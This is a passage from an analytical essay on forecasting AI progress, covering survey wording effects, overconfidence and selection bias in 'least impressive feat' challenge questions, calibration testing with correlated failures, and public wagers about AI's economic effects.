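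Earlier questions may also have affected the answers. People in the occupations group first estimated when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated. They then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last automated and estimated a date for that too, before being asked about "all occupations". Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the word "task" does not bring to mind.

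It may also have started a sequence in which each answer had to be later than the one before. A person who says ten years for truck drivers and then moves each answer further out could end at a later date than they would have given if asked about all occupations first. The final answer does have to be at least as late as the one before it, because all occupations can't be automatable before the last one is.

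In the 2016 survey, respondents expected retail salespeople to be automatable in 10 to 20 years and surgeons in 31 to 46, depending on where the respondents had studied. If they saw the jobs in the order in which the survey's authors list them, with the surgeon before the salesperson, they were willing to give an earlier date after a later one. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia put all occupations at 104 years and AI researcher at 109. These answers are incoherent, because AI researcher is one of the occupations, but a strict rule of "always later" would have produced the reverse.

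People who had studied in North America expected machines to do every task in 74 years, but the job of AI researcher in 124. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109. Most of the gap between the forecasts for all tasks and all occupations was therefore already present for one desk job, so physical work can hardly explain it. The remaining explanations are that particular jobs bring obstacles to mind, that people read "automatable" as "automated", and, to some extent, that the clause about disruption was missing. AI Impacts could test the first by asking half of the occupations group about all occupations before mentioning any particular job.

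### From dating an event to naming one

All of these surveys name an event and ask for a year or a probability. A challenge question asks for the event instead, so the survey results don't carry over directly. The closest question in the AI Impacts survey asks for an occupation that will be among the last to be automated, which also makes people search for an extreme case. In 2023 the most common answers fell under "Computer and Mathematical" jobs (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). AI researchers most often picked jobs like their own. They may be right about those jobs, or they may just know more about what makes their own work hard. If the second explanation is correct, people answering a challenge question will tend to name feats from their own field, where they can think of the most obstacles.

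Three older findings from the psychology of judgment give a more specific idea of what to expect, though they come from general research on confidence, not from studies of AI forecasts.

In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked how sure they were of their choice. People were less overconfident when they first listed reasons for and against each answer. In a second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote down a reason supporting it, a reason against it, or one of each. Only the contrary reason improved the match between confidence and accuracy. The supporting reason made no real difference, probably because people think of supporting reasons unprompted.

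The prompt "Name something that will not happen" invites only reasons why it won't. A panellist who thinks of a robot putting away dishes will recall that glasses are slippery and cupboards differ, and may stop there. If the finding applies here, the same panellist would become less confident if asked to describe one way somebody might do it by the deadline. To stay at 95%, the panellist would then have to name a more impressive feat.

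Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found that people asked about quantities were only mildly overconfident when they chose between two possible answers, but much more overconfident when they gave a range that they were, say, 80% sure contained the answer. Those ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. People giving ranges did better when they estimated the low and high ends separately, and better still when they also estimated a middle value.

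This matters if the panellist who chose Winograd schemas started from a range, such as the 90% interval of 58% to 78% in the earlier example. If that interval were only 40% as wide as it should be, a calibrated one would run from 43% to 93%, and the safe mark would be above 93% rather than above 78%. If errors follow a bell curve, a claim made at 95% confidence from the narrow interval would fail about a quarter of the time. The 40% figure is at the bad end of Soll and Klayman's results, and forecasters may do better on a challenge because it asks for only one end of the range. The results still suggest that a forecaster would do better to choose a mark first and then ask, as a separate yes-or-no question, how likely anyone is to pass it.

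Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, deal with the effect of listing cases. In one of their studies, people judged how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average was 58%. When people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. In the theory, a person's probability for *A* as against *B* depends on the support *s* that comes to mind for each description:

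P(*A* rather than *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

Splitting *A* into *A*₁ and *A*₂ does not change the event, but it can increase the total support and cannot reduce it, so *s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster's support for "nobody builds the dish robot" is 9 and her support for "somebody builds it" is 1. She will be 90% confident that nobody does. If a colleague then mentions a well-funded laboratory, a purpose-built machine and a new training method, with supports of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the total for "somebody" rises to 1.8 and her confidence falls to 9/10.8, or 83%. Listing separate obstacles would raise her confidence. The theory therefore predicts that confidence in a negative forecast will depend on which outcome has been broken into cases, and a bare challenge breaks up neither. The theory also fits the gap between tasks and occupations,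 because people who have just gone through several jobs have in effect listed ways full automation could fail to happen.

The 2023 survey may show the same effect. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues report that 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. When the question specified people's inability to control AI as the cause, 51% did. The second event is narrower, so it can't be more likely. But about 1,300 people answered the first version and 660 the second, so the four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

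Grace and colleagues cite a study that found a far larger effect. College graduates estimated existential risks from AI, and those who saw example odds for other rare events gave much lower answers. Estimates under different wordings differed by a factor of almost a million. Grace and colleagues think that expertise and quantitative training may protect AI researchers from swings of that size. Even so, explaining "95% sure" to a panel by comparing it to other risks could change the answers.

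### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested the challenge wording. A useful one would randomly assign forecasters to two groups. The first would get the panel's question with a number added: "Name the least impressive thing that you are at least 95% sure no AI will do within two years." The second would give a probability for each of perhaps 60 feats drawn from answers in a pilot study. For each person in the second group, the researchers would then select the least impressive feat that the person gave at least a 95% chance of not happening. Judges who didn't know which group a feat came from would rate how impressive it was, and after two years they would check which feats AI had achieved.

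If the wording makes no difference, the two groups should name about equally impressive feats, and their forecasts should fail about equally often. If the first group names more impressive feats, a timid reply on stage may reflect the difficulty of searching for a feat on the spot more than the speaker's beliefs. If the first group names less impressive feats but its forecasts fail more often, the wording is leading people to make claims they would not endorse after working through a list. A third group could answer the challenge after writing down one way their forecast might fail, which would test whether the results of Koriat and colleagues apply here.

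Suppose that 5% of the claims in one group fail and 15% in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 140 people in each group, assuming one independent claim per person. Real claims about AI wouldn't be fully independent, so the researchers would need more people and preferably several starting dates. Existing surveys are easily large enough for this. In 2023 AI Impacts gave each respondent only four tasks from a list of 39 and still collected around 250 estimates for each task.

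## Why a task picked for being unimpressive is easy to misjudge

Searching for an answer to a challenge question can make a forecaster too confident in the one she picks, even if the question is clearly worded and her estimates are unbiased on average. She is looking for tasks that AI seems very unlikely to do soon, and a task can seem that way either because AI is unlikely to do it or because she has underestimated the probability.

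Suppose a forecaster considers 200 tasks. For 100 of them, the true chance that AI will do the task within two years is 2%, and for the other 100 it is 20%. "True chance" here means the probability she would arrive at if she had unlimited time to study today's evidence. She judges 80 tasks in each group correctly and mistakes the other 20 for tasks in the other group. Her errors balance, so her average estimate is 11%, the same as the average true chance.

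She now keeps only the tasks she put at 2%. There are 100 of them, 80 with a true chance of 2% and 20 with a true chance of 20%. Their average true chance is (80 × 2% + 20 × 20%)/100 = 5.6%, nearly three times her estimate. Her overestimates no longer balance her underestimates, because the tasks she wrongly put at 20% are not on the list.

She must then name the least impressive task on the list. Easier tasks tend to look less impressive, so this makes her more likely to pick one of the 20 that she misjudged. If she always picks one of those, the claims she makes with 98% confidence will hold only 80% of the time.

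### The correction in log-odds

Real tasks have more than two levels of difficulty. A more general model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is a probability. Log-odds are 0 at 50%, about −2.9 at 5% and about −3.9 at 2%. They have no upper or lower limit, so an error can go equally far in either direction.

Assume that the true log-odds of the tasks she considers follow a bell curve with mean *m* and variance *t*². Her estimate of each equals the truth plus random noise, which has mean zero and variance *s*². Once she has an estimate, the best guess at the truth is

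*m* + *t*²/(*t*² + *s*²) × (estimate − *m*).

The fraction is the share of the variation in her estimates that comes from real differences between tasks. If there is no noise, the fraction is 1 and the best guess is her estimate. As noise increases, the best guess moves closer to *m*, the value for a typical task.

If *m* = 0 and *t* = *s*, a typical task has an even chance and noise accounts for half the variation. Suppose she puts a task at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. The formula halves the log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds, and gives 1 to 7, or 12.5%. This is the median for the true chance. The average is higher because the true chance can be further above 12.5% than below it. If *t* and *s* are both 2, the average is about 19%, so claims she makes at 98% will hold about 81% of the time.

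The size of the correction depends on the kind of task and how noisy the forecaster's judgment is. The table gives the median true chance for tasks she puts at 2%.

| Chance for a typical task of that kind | Little noise (*s* = *t*/2) | Equal noise (*s* = *t*) | Much noise (*s* = 2*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 4% | 12.5% | 31% |
| 87.5% | 6% | 27% | 69% |

The bottom row is the most worrying. If most tasks as unimpressive as the one she names are done within two years, her belief that this one won't be is an exception to the pattern, and exceptions are more often mistakes. To answer a challenge question, she has to look for such exceptions. The right-hand column probably applies to someone who names a task from an unfamiliar field.

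Psychologists have found both noise and selection in quiz experiments like those of Koriat and colleagues. Erev and colleagues (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and found that the same data could make people look overconfident or underconfident, depending on the method of analysis. They explained this with a model much like the one above, in which people report a true judgment plus random error.

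In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) compared 35 sets of questions drawn at random from a defined population, such as all large German cities, with 95 sets that researchers had selected in other ways. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds, but people got 72% of the random questions right and only 64% of the others, perhaps because quiz writers like questions with surprising answers.

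Critics had objected that random questions are easier, so Juslin and colleagues matched the harder sets by difficulty. Overconfidence was still 10 percentage points for the selected questions and 5 for the random ones. Other psychologists maintain that people are overconfident even on randomly chosen questions. The results also come from quiz questions that the experimenters selected, on subjects in which nobody had professional expertise. They support the direction of the effect, but I would not use them to estimate its size for an AI researcher on a stage.

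### The optimizer's curse

A similar problem occurs in decision analysis. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a manager who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. This is because the chosen project is likely to be one whose value the manager overestimated.

In their simplest example, three projects are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the manager who picks that project is disappointed by 0.85 on average. When the true values differ, the best project is more likely to have the highest estimate, and the average disappointment shrinks. The 2006 paper overstated how quickly it shrinks because the simulation contained an error. *Correction to “The Optimizer's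 Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.54, instead of 0.22, when the true values are one standard deviation apart. Even then, the manager picks the best project only 73% of the time.

Challenge questions fall under the closely spaced case because tasks can vary in difficulty by small steps. The tasks near a forecaster's confidence bar will have nearly the same true chance of being done by AI soon, so small errors in the forecaster's estimates will determine which ones clear the bar.

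The analogy isn't exact, since the manager wants the most extreme estimate and the forecaster wants the least impressive task that she thinks is unlikely enough. But a longer search, though it produces a sharper answer, also gives her more chances to fool herself. Suppose that some unimpressive tasks each have a true chance of 20%, and that the noise in her log-odds is independent across tasks, with a standard deviation of one. She will put any one of them below 5% only about 6% of the time. If she considers ten, the chance that she puts at least one below 5% is 46%, and if she considers thirty it is 84%.

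Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the curse makes a naive estimate of the result too optimistic but doesn't mean the optimizer is making bad decisions. A forecaster can likewise name a sensible task and attach the wrong number to it. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper about choosing the best treatment after a randomized experiment, also separates the regret from picking the wrong treatment and the error in estimating the chosen one's effect. It finds that the best correction depends on which of the two the decision-maker cares about.

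With a challenge question, though, an error in her estimate can also lead her to name the wrong task, because the estimate determines which tasks she may name. With *m* = 0 and *t* = *s*, a task has a corrected chance of 2% only if her first estimate was about 0.04% (odds of 1 to 2,401). She would have to pass over every task that first seemed to have a 2% chance and name something more impressive.

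### A forecaster who has already corrected

One could reply that a good forecaster makes these adjustments before giving a probability. If she gives tasks a 2% chance after allowing for noise, for how often AI succeeds at tasks of that kind and for how unimpressive they look, then AI will do about 2% of them. Choosing among those tasks by impressiveness introduces no bias, because her probabilities already account for it.

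This reply is correct. Smith and Winkler propose the same remedy, combining each estimate with what one believed about such options beforehand, and call it "disciplined skepticism". The selection effect is therefore a reason to ask how a forecaster arrived at a number, but it can't show by itself that any particular answer was overconfident.

The correction is hard to apply because it needs reasonable values for *m*, *t* and *s*. If a panellist believes that real differences between tasks are twice as large as the noise in her estimates (*t* = 2*s*) when the two are equal, she will correct 2% to about 4% instead of 12.5%. Companies that run many experiments are better able to estimate these values. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correction of this family reduced bias in real evaluations at Meta, even where the assumptions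 behind it were substantially wrong. But Meta can look up how earlier experiments turned out, whereas a panellist has no comparable record for tasks that AI has never done. She may have learned from experience to distrust her first impressions, but it is hard to know by how much.

Her correction also covers only her own search. If fifty people answer on a forum and a reader picks out the boldest answer, the one that rules out the least impressive task, the reader has added another round of selection. This resembles an auction for a building contract, in which the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost. A commenter on Gelman's post raised this example, known as the winner's curse, and Gelman agreed that the mathematical structure is similar. The other 49 people declined to rule out anything so easy, and their caution is evidence that was not available to the person who gave the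 boldest answer.

### What a batch of answers can reveal

We can't tell from one answer whether the forecaster made the correction, so the natural test is to collect many answers and count the failures. A single failure proves little. If calibrated forecasters make ten independent claims at 95% confidence, there is a 40% chance that at least one will fail. Exactly one failure in ten is slightly more likely if the claims are 95% reliable (32%) than if they are only 80% reliable (27%).

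80% is a reasonable alternative reliability to test against, because in the model with *m* = 0 and *t* = *s* = 2, claims stated at 95% hold only about 75% of the time. The table gives a threshold number of failures that a calibrated group would seldom reach, and the chance that groups of different reliability reach it.

| Independent claims at 95% | Failures needed | If 95% reliable | If 90% reliable | If 80% reliable |
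|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 or more | 1.2% | 7% | 32% |
| 20 | 4 or more | 1.6% | 13% | 59% |
| 40 | 6 or more | 1.4% | 21% | 84% |

Four failures in twenty claims would be good evidence of overconfidence. Four or more failures are about 37 times as likely if the claims are 80% reliable as if they are calibrated, so someone who initially thought the two equally likely should end up about 97% sure that the group was overconfident. But a group with 80% reliability would have fewer than four failures, and so pass the test, 41% of the time. A test with forty claims would detect this overconfidence fairly dependably, but would still usually miss it in a group with 90% reliability.

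### Failures that come together

All of these figures assume that the claims are independent, which is a poor assumption for forecasts about AI. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, the gain came from the new training method and did not require much more computing power in training. A sceptic who had made one cautious claim about science questions and another about mathematics could have been wrong about both for the same reason.

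It is less clear how far that one method's effects reached. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index combining many tests began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. However, a forum post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, notes that the faster trend seems to have started around February or March of that year, months before the first o1 model came out in September, and that several models without this training also fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that AI may also have improved less on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Claims about mathematics and programming are therefore more likely to fail together than claims about mathematics and dishes.

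A shared cause of failure can make the test much weaker. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone finds a powerful new training method within the two years. If that happens, each of twenty claims has a 32% chance of failing. Otherwise each has a 2% chance. Each claim's overall chance of failure is 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%, so a forecaster who gives every claim 95% is perfectly calibrated. Yet the chance of four or more failures is about 9%, compared with 1.6% if the claims failed independently, because the new method would make many claims likely to fail together.

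An overconfident group might also say 95% when the chance that someone finds the new method is really 60%. Their claims are right 80% of the time overall, and they have four or more failures about 55% of the time. That is only about six times as often as the calibrated group, compared with 37 times as often when the claims were independent. If nobody finds the method, which happens 40% of the time, the overconfident group will probably have no failures.

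Adding more claims about the same two years does little to help. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, work this out for election forecasters, who predict dozens of state results that tend to go wrong together. If a forecaster makes *N* forecasts in each of *T* periods, the variance of the measured accuracy is

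σ²(1 − ρ)/(*NT*) + σ²ρ/*T*,

where σ² is the variance of a single result and ρ is the correlation between any two results in the same period. A larger *N* shrinks the first term and leaves the second untouched. In the example with the 10% chance of a new method, ρ is about 0.17. Twenty claims are then worth about as much as five independent ones, and even a million would be worth only about six.

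Judging forecasters by one period can also introduce a selection effect. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster who treats an election result as certain and bases every other forecast on it. Half the time this gives an excellent record, so whoever comes top of a large field has probably made such a bet and looks better than they are. A sceptic who assumes that no new training method will appear is making the same kind of bet.

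Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each, so that a single hidden event can't affect all the results. If the twenty claims were spread over five separate two-year periods, four to a period, they would take ten years to collect and would count as about 13 independent claims, assuming the periods are independent of each other.

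## Reputation, money and the willingness to answer

Testing forecasters over many periods requires people who keep making specific claims in public, and they have little reason to do so. Mowshowitz, in his reply to Yudkowsky, imagines a panellist who has worked out an honest answer (the robot and the dishes) and must decide whether to say it. Answering would gain little beyond showing the questioner that somebody is willing to answer and giving the audience a little of an expert's intuition.

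Answering can hurt a forecaster's reputation whether or not the forecast holds. If it fails, people may laugh, panic or stop trusting the forecaster. If it barely holds, say because the best Winograd score reaches 78% after a forecast that nobody would reach 80%, the forecaster looks wrong and lucky. If nobody comes close, the forecaster looks foolish for choosing something so safe. Mowshowitz adds that most people find a forecast that really is 98% likely to hold hopelessly conservative, while one made up on the spot and labeled "98%" probably isn't that reliable.

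He thinks the incentives for long-range forecasts also favour caution. Somebody who says AGI is near will look foolish if it doesn't arrive, and if it does, nobody will care who predicted it. "Decades" is therefore the comfortable answer, whatever the speaker believes.

### The panellist's payoffs

Invented numbers make the argument easier to judge. Suppose a speaker gains 1 point for a sharp claim that holds and loses 20 for one that fails. The speaker also loses 1 point for a claim so safe that it sounds evasive, even if it holds, and neither gains nor loses points by staying silent.

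| Reply | Chance that the claim holds | If it holds | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "No AI will do everything humans can" | Almost 100% | −1 | −20 | About −1 |
| The dishes, if the answer has no effect on anyone | 97% | +1 | −20 | +0.37 |
| The dishes, allowing for someone to take up the task | 94% | +1 | −20 | −0.26 |
| The dishes, if the speaker's "97%" claims hold 80% of the time | 80% | +1 | −20 | −3.2 |

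With these payoffs, the panellist does better to answer than to stay silent only if the claim has more than a 20/21 (95.2%) chance of holding. Even a panellist who is "very confident" by most people's standards can fall short of that.

The fourth row allows for the Hassabis effect. Suppose the answer has a 10% chance of prompting a listener to take up the task, and this effort has a 30% chance of succeeding if nobody would otherwise have done it. The claim's chance of holding then falls from 97% to 0.97 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.3), or about 94%, which is enough to make silence the better choice.

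The effect should be largest for tasks that nobody has worked on, since one new team could determine whether they get done. It should be smaller for Winograd schemas, because many language researchers were already trying to improve those scores. Mowshowitz asks whether Yudkowsky's essay sped up work on either task, but gives no evidence that it did. He also points out that the effect makes the answers look worse in hindsight, since some unimpressive things will remain undone only because nobody named them.

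The conclusion assumes that silence carries no penalty. If silence also loses a point, the panellist should speak whenever the claim has more than a 19/21, or 90.5%, chance of holding. Yudkowsky's essay about the panel's silence may have increased the penalty for later panels. That would produce more answers, but the additional ones would come from less confident panellists.

### Forecasters who want to look well informed

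Economists have studied a similar problem among professional forecasters. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen's *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006) models forecasters who want an audience to think they have good information. The audience judges a forecaster's talent from the forecast and the eventual outcome.

Suppose the consensus date for some milestone is 2060. A forecaster's private evidence points to 2030, and she gives the two dates equal weight, so her honest forecast is 2045. An audience that takes this forecast at face value will work out that her evidence pointed to 2030. But she expects the milestone around 2045, so she would look better informed if the audience thought her evidence had pointed there. To give that impression, she must announce a date halfway between 2045 and 2060, so her wish to look accurate moves her forecast towards the consensus.

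If the audience understands this incentive, it will stop taking exact dates at face value. In the model, forecasters can then credibly convey only rough categories, such as "early" or "late", and "AGI is very far off" is about that precise. Ottaviani and Sørensen also analyse a contest in which only the best forecaster wins a prize. There the incentive is reversed, and forecasters exaggerate their differences from the consensus to stand out. This contest may describe writers competing for attention better than it describes professors on a panel.

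Some evidence for the pull towards consensus comes from stock analysts. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000), Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate or bold forecasts, and that they also stayed closer to the consensus. Famous AI researchers have little reason to fear for their jobs, so if the finding carries over, career risk is a weak explanation for the panel's silence, and embarrassment is a better one.

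A challenge question also gives cautious panellists no consensus to follow. A stock analyst can see what other analysts expect and stay close to it, but a cautious panellist asked to name the least impressive thing AI won't do can only stay silent or make a very safe claim.

People do check old claims about AI. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander tells Pinker, a psychologist, that he seems to have doubted with each new GPT model since 2019 that AI would get any more intelligent. Alexander imagines reading Pinker's words back to him on a stage and asking "Really? Really?" after each sentence. A panellist who expected that treatment might reasonably consider a failed claim much worse than losing 20 points.

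### Turning stakes into probabilities

A wager is a challenge question with a price attached. Somebody who risks *S* to win *W*, and thinks the chance of winning is *p*, gains on average if *pW* is greater than (1 − *p*)*S*. That is the same as

*p* > *S*/(*S* + *W*).

Risking $9 to win $1 therefore pays only for somebody more than 90% sure. The same formula gives the panellist's break-even point, with 20 points of reputation at risk to win one.

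Two people can both expect to gain from a bet whenever their probabilities differ. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reports such a difference in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students, by the 2025 contest. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Suppose their probabilities were exactly 8% and 16%, and Yudkowsky had paid Christiano $12 for a promise of $100 if an AI had that ability by then. Yudkowsky would have valued the promise at $16 and Christiano at $8, so each would have expected to gain $4.

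In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores, each with five of the six problems solved. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result should double the odds in favour of whatever view of AI progress led to Yudkowsky's forecast. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only 1.1 (92/84). Both forecasts scored worse than a 50% forecast would have, with Brier penalties of about 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky, against 0.25.

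### Freddie deBoer's offer

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, challenged Alexander to bet $5,000, apparently at even odds, on whether AI would disrupt the economy within three years. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces the 17 conditions, all of which must be true on 14 February 2029 for deBoer to win.

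| Measure | What deBoer needs |
|---|---|
| US unemployment | No higher than 18% |
| US GDP after inflation | Between 30% below and 35% above its level in February 2026 |
| Labour productivity | Growth of no more than 8% in any year or 20% over the three years |
| S&P 500 share index | Between 60% below and 225% above its level in February 2026 |
| Professional and business services jobs | Down by no more than 35% |
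| Each occupational category | Fewer than half its jobs lost |

In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes deBoer's explanation that he chose economic statistics because they are more or less objective. AGI has no scientific definition, deBoer argues, so people can keep changing what they mean by it.

When the page was copied in late February, Manifold's traders gave deBoer only a 61% chance of winning on these terms, even though the limits look generous. GDP could grow by about 10% a year and productivity by about 6% a year without breaking their limits. If the conditions were independent and equally likely to hold, each would need a 97% chance of holding for deBoer's overall chance to be 61%.

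The traders' comments suggest that the condition about job losses within occupational categories accounts for most of the doubt. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into about two dozen major groups and roughly 800 detailed occupations, such as interpreters and translators, and the offer doesn't say which of these count as a "category". If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half its jobs in three years, independently of the others, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 2% for the major groups but 55% for the detailed occupations. Kling thought deBoer might have been rash to include this condition, and otherwise gave him about a 60% chance. In *zeshen's shortform*, the forum user zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except this one.

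Alexander did not accept the bet but made a counter-offer. According to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026), he replied that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that such large economic effects might take a few more years, so he offered to make "the same bet for 2036". The article calls this an acceptance. The two had not settled on a bet by 18 February, when deBoer gave an interview that TBPN Digest summarised in *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). In that summary, deBoer accuses Alexander of making an extravagant claim and retreating to a more modest one when pressed.

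That seems unfair to Alexander, whose published timelines give him good reason to refuse the three-year version. A few months later, in *My AI Opinions*, he gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, meaning AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He also gave a 25% chance that AI would actually be doing half of those jobs less than three years after that. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 6%, and even then the change might come after the bet had ended. A smaller disruption could still break one of the 17 limits, but someone with these views has no obvious reason to take the bet at even odds.

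The accusation has more force against people who predict faster change than Alexander does, though deBoer made his offer to Alexander. The article on the wagers quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, saying in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Someone 80% sure that this would break one of deBoer's limits should expect to gain an average of $3,000 from an even $5,000 bet.

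Alexander's counter-offer would also need new limits. A 35% ceiling on GDP growth allows about 10% a year over three years but only about 3% a year over ten, not far above normal US growth. With the original limits, deBoer could lose the ten-year bet because of strong growth that had little to do with AI.

### Bets that people have agreed

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a much larger wager, agreed in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if real US GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win otherwise. Ho put up $200,000 of his side's $240,000.

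Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet at odds of 10:1 on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They drew the criteria from two of Marcus's earlier essays. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks, such as following the plot of a new film and writing legal briefs without inventing cases. Three of the tasks call for Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, and Brundage cannot win unless AI can do at least one of these three. The loser pays a charity chosen by the winner.

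| Bet | Sceptics risk | Other side risks | How sure the other side must be to gain | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deBoer's offer (not accepted) | $5,000 | $5,000 | 50% | February 2029 |
| Growth bet | $240,000 | $60,000 | 20% | End of 2033 |
| Marcus and Brundage | $2,000 | $20,000 | 91% | End of 2027 |

The stakes of a bet are better evidence of each side's confidence than the labels "sceptic" and "believer". In the growth bet, MacAskill's side can expect to profit even if it thinks explosive growth is unlikely, while Moll's side must be more than 80% sure it won't happen. Marcus needs only a 9% chance that AI will fall short to expect a profit from his bet, so agreeing to it is weak evidence that he was very confident in his negative forecast.

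In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a $5,000 bet that runs to the end of 2044. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but is unsure whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan expects the change to take decades, as it did with electricity.

An earlier bet by Caplan is closer to a challenge question. In early 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on one of his economics midterms, he bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 earned an A on one of them that March, within months of the start of the six-year bet, though a single A doesn't decide it.

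### What the money improves and what it distorts

Betting encourages people to write careful terms. The growth bet measures from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession can't count as explosive growth. The prospect of a payout also gives other people a reason to look for loopholes, and Manifold's traders soon found the problem with deBoer's job categories.

A bet with precise terms can still fail to test the disagreement. One commenter on Manifold refused to bet either way on deBoer's offer. The commenter objected that deBoer would win even if growth just inside the limits was unprecedented and supported Alexander's view, and that Alexander would win if one small occupation collapsed while the rest of the economy stayed normal. In a comment under Kling's post, evidently written by deBoer himself, deBoer said he found it hard to set limits that a catastrophe unrelated to AI would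 not break. He noted that unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI.

A wager makes bluffing costly only if the stake matters to the person betting. Publicity can offset a small stake. deBoer writes that he hoped to "get a little juice" from challenging Alexander. If the attention from an even $5,000 bet is worth $2,000 to a writer, win or lose, the writer can expect to profit with any chance of winning above 30%. Sending the money to charity may also make losing less painful. Ho's $200,000 is harder to dismiss as a publicity expense.

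Bets also give a skewed sample of opinion. The people most likely to accept an open offer are those who disagree most or who know something the offerer doesn't, so the offerer has reason to ask for better odds than their own probability suggests. Someone who refuses a bet may have been bluffing, but they may also distrust the terms or dislike gambling.

With AI there is the further problem that money may be worth less to the winner in the very world where the winner collects it. Let *v* be the value of a dollar in that world compared with a dollar in an ordinary one. A person who expects rapid change then gains on average only if

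*p* > *S*/(*S* + *vW*).

MacAskill's side risks $1 to win $4 if explosive growth happens. If a dollar would keep its full value after such growth, the bet is worth taking at any chance of winning above 20%. If a dollar would lose half its value, the chance must be above 33%. That drop in value would also make the loss matter less to Moll's side, so it could accept the bet at a higher chance of explosive growth. The 4:1 odds may therefore understate how likely both sides think such growth is.

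The distortion may be modest in this case. If incomes have risen by 15% and a dollar's value is inversely proportional to income, *v* is about 0.87 and the threshold rises only from 20% to 22%. It would rise further for someone who expected a much larger boom to begin that year. The problem is worst for bets on human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

One remedy is for the sceptic to pay first. In 2017 Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. But this makes the bet a loan at about 5.5% a year after inflation, so somebody willing to borrow at that rate could accept without believing that AI is dangerous. For a borrower who discounts the future at 3% a year, the deal is worth taking only if the chance of AI ending the world by then is above about 27%.

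### deBoer's objection to argument by prediction

deBoer himself doesn't think forecasts should carry much weight in this debate. He writes that he will take extreme claims about AI seriously when people can show him the effects now, and he presents the bet as the only way left to get a hearing for scepticism. In his view, the person who makes an extraordinary claim has to supply the evidence, and a confident description of the future isn't evidence.

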